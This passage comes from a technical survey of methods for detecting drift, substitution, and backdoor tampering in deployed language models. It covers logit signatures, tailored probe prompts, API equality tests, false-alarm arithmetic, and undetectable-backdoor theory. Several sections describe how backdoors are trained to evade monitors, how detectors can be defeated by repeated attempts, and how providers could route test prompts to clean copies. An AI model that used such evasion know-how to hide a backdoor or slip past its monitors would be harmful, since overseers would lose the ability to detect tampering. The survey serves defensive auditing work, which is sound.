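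A detected shift doesn't necessarily matter. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, measures general changes in language separately from changes in predicted toxicity and the model's confidence. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model less accurate, with a proof that depends on assumptions about the shift. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates quality from the entropy of a model's outputs. For some models, its estimates for different categories of conversation correlated with a language model judge's scores at up to 0.91.

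### Has the model changed, or the data?

All these tests respond to changes in activations, which a new model can cause as easily as new inputs. Users can also confuse the two. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts unannounced model updates and shifted inputs in the same class of failure, since both make a model's behaviour drift without any change visible to the user. In its example, developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. The change came to light after about a week, through posts on developer forums.

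An operator can tell whether the inputs or the system changed by running the fixed test inputs from the first section alongside the live traffic. If the statistics shift only on live traffic, the inputs have changed, but if they also shift on the fixed inputs, the model or its serving software has changed.

Suppose the live lengths average 50.0 over many inputs, and 100 fixed prompts average 49.20. The average over a window of 400 live inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, as before. The fixed-prompt average is much steadier because each prompt is compared with its own earlier value. If rounding changes each length by about 0.05 from run to run, independently for each prompt, the average varies by only 0.005.

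| Live average | Fixed-prompt average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1 | 49.20 | The inputs changed |
| 51.1 | 50.30 | The model or its software changed |
| 51.1 | 49.60 | The model or its software changed, and perhaps the inputs too |
| 50.1 | 49.26 | The model or its software changed slightly |

In the last row, the average for live traffic has moved by one standard deviation and the average for the fixed prompts by twelve. The fixed prompts can therefore reveal a change in the model that monitoring only live traffic would miss.

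The third row is ambiguous because a change in the model may affect live inputs more than the fixed prompts. If the operator has kept a trusted copy of the old system, they can replay the new live inputs through it to see how much of the rise comes from the inputs. If those inputs average 50.7 on the old system, they account for 0.7 of the rise, and the changed model or software accounts for the remaining 0.4. A hash of the weights can show whether the model file has changed.

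The fixed prompts need to pass through the same software as the live requests. If the operator's software adds a hidden instruction to live requests only, and somebody edits that instruction, the statistics will change for the live requests but not for the fixed prompts. The operator would then wrongly attribute the change to the users' inputs.

The operator also has to measure how much the results from the fixed prompts vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in written answers by repeating identical prompts 20 or 30 times. Activations at the end of a prompt avoid one large source of variation, the random choice of words, because the model computes them before it picks any.

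## What can be checked when the weights and activations are hidden?

Recording activations on fixed prompts requires access to the model's internals. Many people can use a model only through a company's API, which lets software send prompts and receive answers. They see text and sometimes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Log-probabilities have a geometric structure that depends on the last layer's weights, and with the right prompts even plain text can reveal very small changes elsewhere in the model.

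### The space that the outputs occupy

To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final hidden vector h, which has d entries, by an output matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. This gives v scores, called logits. Typically d is a few thousand and v is around 100,000. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all the lists lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

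Take d = 2 and v = 4, with

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [2, 1], [0, 0]]

Suppose a model turns a hidden vector (a, b) into the logits 2a, b, 2a + b and 0. The first two logits then have the same sum as the last two for every prompt. The softmax turns logits into probabilities whose logarithms equal the logits minus a common constant, so p₁p₂ = p₃p₄. When a = b = 1, the probabilities are 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032, and both products are about 0.021. A model with a different output matrix would generally violate this equation.

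Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, use this space as a signature. A user can find it without knowing W, because any d independent outputs define the space, and every later output must be a combination of them. In a test on Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output from the checkpoint at training step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it.

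The same method reveals a model's width. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and the number of independent dimensions stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. They guess the true width is 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs add spurious dimensions.

Tracking both the logits and the space over time can narrow down what a provider changed. If the logits on a fixed prompt change but the space doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or fine-tuned other layers. If the space changes, W has changed too, as in full fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update would change the space in only a few directions, though they leave the method for detecting this to future work. Such a method could work only if the update included W, so it would miss a backdoor planted through the attention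 matrices alone, which leaves the space unchanged.

All this requires the log-probabilities of far more tokens than the handful that APIs normally return. Users can get them through logit bias, an option that adds a constant to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias lifts any chosen tokens into the top five, and the user can then calculate their original probabilities. Recovering one complete output for 100,000 tokens takes about 20,000 requests, and the paper estimates that finding the whole space would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on how stable the API's answers are. A provider can block the method by withdrawing logit bias.

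### The ellipse

Normalization adds a second rule. RMSNorm gives the hidden vector a length of √d before W multiplies it, so in the example a² + b² = 2. Let x = ln p₁ − ln p₄, which equals 2a, and y = ln p₂ − ln p₄, which equals b. Every output then satisfies

(x/2)² + y² = 2

which is an ellipse. Logits of 4, 1, 5 and 0 obey the first rule, but they give 5 instead of 2, so this model can't have produced them.

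Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested the ellipse on four open models. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' linear spaces, so that only the ellipse could distinguish the models. The true source was the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the second-to-last checkpoint of the same model.

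Forging the linear signature takes only about d outputs, where d is the model's width. Fitting the ellipse takes d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, and the computing time grows as d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion parameters. But this also prevents honest outsiders from learning a closed model's ellipse, so they propose that providers give it to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether a model produced a certain output. Anyone can calculate an open model's ellipse from its weights, including a dishonest host, who could then forge outputs that fit.

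The ellipse depends only on W and the final normalization layer, so changes to earlier layers don't affect it either. According to the paper, by 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

### Prompts that react to small changes

*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looks for prompts whose answers are sensitive to changes anywhere in the model. The owner needs the weights to find these prompts, but anyone can then use them to check the model from its text output alone. LM-Fix runs inside the system and checks for an exact match with a stored output, whereas an outside user has to allow for random token sampling.

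The method scores a prompt x by how strongly the entropy of the next token, H = −Σ p ln p, depends on the weights θ:

S(x) = ‖∇H(x; θ)‖

The sensitivity S(x) is the length of the vector that lists how fast the entropy H(x) changes with each weight. Suppose a small change in the weights moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 on one prompt, but doesn't change them on another. The entropy on the first prompt rises from 0.33 to 0.50, so that prompt is better for detecting the change. A prompt with high entropy makes even the intact model's answers erratic, so the search maximizes S(x) − λH(x), where λ sets how heavily entropy is penalized.

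Hu and colleagues give an incorrect upper bound, H/ln v, on the chance that an intact model outputs anything but its most likely token, where H is the entropy of the token distribution and v is the vocabulary size. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the formula gives 6%, but the true chance is 50%. Low entropy does still make answers steadier, and the alarm doesn't use the formula.

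The alarm has to tolerate changes in temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The owner records the likely tokens for each prompt and their probabilities. The tester then sends the prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules:

1. Raise the alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early. If all unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.1% and the allowed false-alarm rate is 1%, "too early" means within the first 11 answers.
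2. From the 30th answer on, find the temperature that best explains the counts, and raise the alarm if they still don't fit. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, but their order can't change.

The paper's headline figure is 98.80% detection with five prompts under minimal LoRA fine-tuning. In the main text, this figure is for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model after ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, where one prompt detected 37.65%. After complete LoRA fine-tuning on clean data, one prompt detected 32% to 64% of cases across five models, and five prompts detected at least 97.8%.

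The jump in detection from one prompt to five is hard to explain. If the prompts were independent and one alarm out of five were enough, the detection rate would rise from 37.65% to about 91%, but the false-positive rate on the same model would also rise, from 1.5% to about 7%. The paper reports that it fell to 0.5%. Hu and colleagues must be pooling the evidence in some other way, which they don't describe.

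The prompts are strings of gibberish, so a dishonest provider could recognize them and send them to an untampered copy of the model. Scattering the 20 tokens through 100 tokens of ordinary text makes them far less conspicuous.

### Comparing a service with a reference

A customer without specially built prompts can compare the model's answers to ordinary prompts with those of a reference. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights, run on a trusted machine. For a closed model, it can only be the same service at an earlier date, so the comparison won't reveal tampering that happened before the first measurement.

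*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies maximum mean discrepancy to whole answers, measuring the similarity of two answers by the number of positions where both have the same token. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one company, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's weights. They set the false-positive rate at 1%, so fewer than one endpoint should fail by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the outputs of its Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5-Turbo's were. A failed test doesn't show that the answers were worse, or why they differed.

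Mild quantization is harder to detect. Gao and colleagues' test had much less power against 16-bit versions of 32-bit models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the service's answers among many from a reference model. Neither this test nor two others reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model, though all three detected hidden jailbreak prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models score almost the same as the originals on benchmarks, so benchmark scores are also a poor way to detect quantization. RESF's tailored prompts did better, detecting an 8-bit Mistral model 62% of the time with one prompt and nearly always with five.

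Such tests are much cheaper when the API returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they average each token's log-probability over several requests in each of two periods, then take the mean absolute difference across tokens. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4, the statistic is 0.2. They then shuffle the requests between the periods and recompute the statistic many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

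On 290 altered versions of five models, this test had a higher AUROC than Gao's (0.915 against 0.670). Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, even with a prompt unrelated to the training data. It may therefore be possible to detect a backdoor without its trigger, since planting one also changes ordinary outputs. LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change to detect. In one Qwen model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

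Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a test that uses text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits, so tied tokens each appear half the time. If a tiny change in the weights opens a gap of 0.001, the odds barely change at T = 1, but at T = 0.0001 they become about 22,000 to 1, and one of the tokens almost never appears.

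Rounding and small variations between runs make near-ties behave like exact ties, which should almost never occur. Sending short prompts three times each and keeping those with mixed answers produced at least one suitable prompt on more than 70% of 131 commercial endpoints. A single tied prompt is weak evidence because its three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the test averages over five.

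| Test | Needs from the API | Answers per check | Result on altered models | Result on real services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's equality test | Text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 77.4% median power | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10, one token each | AUROC 0.915 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Tied prompts | Text | 15, one token each | AUROC 0.9 | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

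Few of the suspected changes have an independent explanation. One of the eight detected with tied prompts matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. When the log-probability team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability.

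New graphics cards or software can also trigger these tests. *DiFR* (2025) removes one source of noise, the random choice of tokens, by giving the service and the reference the same random seed, but this requires the provider's cooperation. Providers can also obstruct a test without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

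When a service acts as an agent, a test can examine its choice of tools instead of its choice of words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies maximum mean discrepancy to how often a service picks each tool in a set of standard situations.

### Measuring power use

The owner of a device can measure the electricity a model uses, which a cloud customer can't. Paul and Zuzak (2025) did this in *Michscan* for small networks on a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors and wearables. Different weights make the chip's circuits switch differently, which slightly changes the power they draw.

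While the device is known to be clean, the owner runs one test input 500 times and records the voltage across a resistor. A filter removes most of the noise. One recording becomes the template, and its correlations with the other 499 form the null distribution. Later, the owner runs the same input five more times, correlates the new recordings with the template, and compares the new correlations with the old ones using the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their ranks. The chance that all five rank below all 499 on an unchanged device is about one in 270 billion.

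Paul and Zuzak tested the method on backdoors, poisoned fine-tuning of the last layer, and bit flips that altered only four weights. It made no mistakes in 1,600 cases across four networks. Only 400 of those cases were clean, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence). The one-in-270-billion figure assumes that the five runs are independent, but a warmer room or an ageing component could shift them all at once. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that the test can't distinguish these causes from tampering. The owner has to record a new template for each device and after every approved update.

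## How far can the alarms be trusted?

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 15% of ordinary requests, which are roughly the rates Min and colleagues measured for their layerwise monitor on backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 requests include 100 attacks, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 14,985 of the 99,900 ordinary requests, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are real.

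In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Raising d to 100% would add a single true alarm here. Lowering f does far more. At 1%, about 9% of the alarms would be real, and at 0.1%, about half.

The monitor is more reliable when it passes a request than when it raises an alarm. Only one of the 84,916 requests it passes is an attack. An operator could therefore use its alarms to choose which requests get a slower, more expensive check. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 4% of the requests that both flagged would be attacks. The real share would probably be lower, because both monitors may well flag a harmless question in an unfamiliar language.

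The tolerable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Min's monitor replaces the answer with a fixed message, so the user loses an answer with every false alarm. The checksum scheme for attention described earlier only repeats a calculation, so a false-alarm rate of 5.9% adds little computation.

### Checking one checkpoint before release

The sum changes for a developer who checks a single checkpoint before release. Even a false-positive rate of 15% leads to at most one unnecessary investigation, and the developer can afford to spend days on it. What the result means still depends on how likely tampering was beforehand. For a test with the same 99% and 15%:

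| Chance of tampering before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 5 | 62% | 0.3% |

A failed signature check might justify starting at 1 in 5, but for an ordinary download any starting figure is largely a guess. The last column is the least reliable because it relies on the test catching 99% of tampering, and an unfamiliar kind of backdoor could escape far more than 1% of the time.

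Running the same test again does little to confirm an alarm, because a harmless oddity in the weights will set it off both times. It is more useful to check a different kind of evidence, such as the model's answers to harmful questions.

### Too few independent normal models

These calculations treat the false-positive rate as known, but it has to be estimated from normal cases. By the ranking rule in the first section, n independent unrelated models can't support a false-positive rate below 1/(n + 1). In one test on small networks, Thakur and Khoury had 84 unrelated pairs, but these involved only three reference models. They count the pairs as three independent examples, which gives a limit of 1 in 4, instead of the 1 in 85 that 84 independent examples would give. They therefore report AUROC and make no claim about a particular false-positive rate.

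A threshold can also be tested on the same models that were used to set it. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compare singular values and eigenvalues computed from the query and key matrices of a model's first eight layers. In their main test, known descendants of two 7-billion-parameter models were at a distance below 21 from their originals, and ten unrelated models were above 34. They set the threshold at 24 partly because of that gap, so the lack of errors on those models is weak evidence about new ones. In another test, a heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 was at a distance of 23.25, barely close enough to count as a descendant.

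Normal prompts are easier to collect than normal models, but the same rule applies to them. The 200 clean prompts behind Min's monitor can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. An operator who wanted half the alarms in the opening example to be real would need a rate of 0.1%, which requires at least 999 prompts.

An evaluation with no false alarms can also be misleading. If none of n independent clean cases sets off an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). MIST, which compares activation histograms before and after an update, raised no false alarms on 40 clean models. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, although the target was 0.1%.

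### Many statistics at once

Suppose an operator watches 48 layers separately and sets each alarm so that 1% of normal inputs exceed it. If the layers varied independently, the chance that a normal input sets off at least one alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ = 38%

Neighbouring layers tend to move together, so the real false-alarm rate would lie between 1% and 38%. The standard correction divides the intended rate by the number of statistics. Each layer then gets a rate of 1 in 4,800, which keeps the total at or below 1% whether or not the layers are related. But setting a threshold for so low a rate takes at least 4,799 normal examples, which worsens the shortage of normal cases. Min's monitor avoids the problem by combining all the layers into one distance with one threshold.

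Researchers can run into the same problem before they publish. If they try 16 useless statistics, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 56%. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidates on Llama-3, including attention entropy and vector norms, before choosing the change between neighbouring layers. Luck is unlikely to explain their result, because the chosen statistic separated triggered from clean prompts by 2.2 standard deviations on average and worked better on the two Qwen models and on Gemma than on Llama-3, where they had chosen it.

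### Thresholds that age

Changes from legitimate updates accumulate, so a threshold based on one update becomes too tight after several. If each update moves a statistic up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off when the statistic is more than 3 from its original value, the false-positive rate after one update is 0.27%. After four updates, the standard deviation of the total movement is 2, and the rate is 13%. After nine, the rate is 32%. It climbs faster if the updates tend to push the statistic the same way. The effect appeared in MIST after just one extra clean update, when it flagged 15% of clean models.

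An operator can reduce false alarms by remeasuring the reference after every approved update. But if an approved update contains something harmful, its effects become part of what counts as normal. It seems safer to also keep the oldest trusted reference, with a wider threshold that allows for all the updates since.

Input monitors similarly become less reliable when the traffic changes. One guard model flagged nearly every safe conversation in Swahili until its developers added a few examples.

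### What the evidence rests on

The detectors in earlier sections differ greatly in how severely anyone has tested them.

| Check | Model size, in weights | Models tested | Kind of tampering | Test with an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST: activation histograms | Small image classifier | 40 clean ones, plus backdoored ones | Synthetic | None known |
| AMS: harmful against harmless prompts | Up to at least 9 billion | 14 | Public models that other people modified | None known |
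| Shape of LoRA updates | 2 to 3 billion | 300 test adapters | Synthetic | No |
| TRACE: updates against known examples | 7 to 8 billion | 760 | Synthetic | None known |
| Rebuilt quantized copies | 1.5 billion | One, in several builds | Synthetic | Yes |
| Layerwise monitor | 7 to 14 billion | 56 backdoored versions of four models | Synthetic | Yes, on one model |
| Thakur and Khoury's lineage score | 30 million and 7 billion | 8 small base models; 10 public models against Llama 2 | Derived copies, some of them public | Yes, on small networks |
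| SELF | Up to 8 billion | At least five originals with descendants, and 10 unrelated models | Mostly public descendants | Yes |

Synthetic tampering is convenient because the researcher knows which models were tampered with. But the researcher also picks the trigger, the training recipe and the amount of poisoned data, and a detector may respond to those choices. The intelligence programme partly guarded against this by grading its teams' detectors on models it kept hidden from them, but it had still done the poisoning itself.

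Only AMS was tested on models that other people had changed to get around a safety measure, and it classified just 10 of the 14 correctly. Those people had openly published the models as modified versions. The lineage tests also used real descendants, but most of their makers had documented which models they came from. None of these results shows how a detector performs on tampering that somebody seriously wanted to hide.

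No model in the table has more than 14 billion weights, and Min and colleagues leave models of 32 and 70 billion to future work. Size matters because weight statistics became less useful on large models in the intelligence programme. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models, because these accept too many possible inputs and can respond to triggers as subtle as an abstract idea. That may be too sweeping, since Microsoft's scanner recovered most of the backdoors with short, fixed triggers in its tests, but nobody has shown the same for abstract triggers.

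### Attackers who know the detector

When Min and colleagues trained three backdoors to avoid their monitor, only one largely escaped detection under the strongest attack. A simpler version of the monitor that watched a single layer missed at least 90% of triggered prompts for all three under the same attack. Combining layers therefore helps a good deal, but it raises the false positive rate by up to five percentage points.

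Min and colleagues suggest that an attacker who tried any harder to evade the monitor would stop the backdoor from working. The results for the backdoor that escaped cast doubt on this. The monitor caught all its triggered prompts at the second-strongest setting but missed most of them at the strongest, so good results at a few settings don't rule out a sudden failure at another. They have not run such tests for jailbreaks or injected instructions.

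SELF held up better. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the layers and matrices that the fingerprint uses. The altered copy of Llama-2-7B still stayed within a distance of 17 from the original, well inside the threshold of 24, even after it had become useless as a language model. In a second attack, the attacker tried to make the copy pass for a relative of Qwen2.5-7B. It ended at a distance of about 53 from Qwen and 6 from Llama, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached 4,071 on one test; Zhang and colleagues consider 60 unacceptable. The pruned model, whose developers weren't trying to hide anything, came much closer to escaping detection, at 23.25, so the attacks may not have been the most effective ones.

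Thakur and Khoury's lineage score did worse, since suppressing it in a small network raised the loss only slightly. They counted the score as suppressed once it fell to 0.084, the score of a single independent model. Their rule for a real case uses the highest score among unrelated models, which was 0.20 in a similar benchmark, so evading detection could raise the loss even less. They state that the experiment doesn't establish robustness to other attacks or in other architectures.

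The entropy check for models that read images and the comparison with a clean imitation also weakened when their designers attacked them. In both cases, the backdoor still partly worked.

Defenders ran all of these tests on their own methods, usually with a handful of attempts. An attacker who can run a published detector may keep trying until something passes. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of evading detection, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. A detection rate averaged over a few attempts therefore overstates how reliably the detector would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

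### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, so better statistics can't solve every case. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by altering any application very slightly.

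An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

chance of an alarm on a backdoored model − chance of an alarm on an honest model ≈ 0

The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate has to shrink faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so an efficient test can't detect these backdoors at a rate noticeably above its false-positive rate. Norm profiles, spectra and classifiers that combine them are all efficient tests. One with a false-positive rate of 15% would catch about 15% of these backdoors and have an AUROC of about 0.5.

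The theorem has two versions. The first covers a client who can only send inputs and read outputs. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It isn't designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

The other result concerns a client who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It needs stronger assumptions, such as that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, which designers of quantum-resistant encryption also assume. A statistic that exposed these backdoors would solve such a problem. But the proof covers only particular ways of training networks with one hidden layer, not transformers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

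The theorem also does not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned fine-tuning has no guarantee that it will be undetectable, and many of the detectors described earlier do find such backdoors.

### Does a trusted original help?

A trusted original helps if the tester can compare weights. The definition compares a backdoored model with the honest models that the same training procedure could have produced, and the tester doesn't hold a particular honest copy. With such a copy, a hash or a subtraction would reveal that the weights differ, so this comparison appears to lie outside the theorem. But comparing outputs doesn't help in the version for any classifier, because no efficient method that lacks the key can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree.

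Honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference alone does not prove tampering. If the company that trained the model planted a backdoor during the original training, there is no clean version to compare with.

### Later replies

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks, where even a test with unlimited computing time could gain only a small advantage in detecting the backdoor. They also found that the 2022 work doesn't prove that the key gives its holder more power than an outsider could get without it. For one of the 2022 backdoors, an outsider can do better than the key holder.

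*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model learns an attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

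This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which a company investigating a known incident may have but a buyer checking an unfamiliar model usually doesn't.

Another reply is to remove any backdoor without checking whether there is one, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed is sometimes possible. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and the model is nearly always correct, but an attacker has made it return 0 for the input 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 12, asks the model about 7 + 12 = 19 and about 12, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get 57 − 36 = 21. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this gives a wrong result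 at most 2% of the time, so the median of many results, each using a new random number, is almost certainly right.

The published methods use random inputs that each look like ordinary data, and they need no access to the weights. But they require the right answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function, and nobody knows such a pattern for the answers of a general language model.

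A client could also ask for proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure. The 2022 paper notes that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach would suit a client who specifies the whole procedure and only rents the computing power, but a client who also relies on the developer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.
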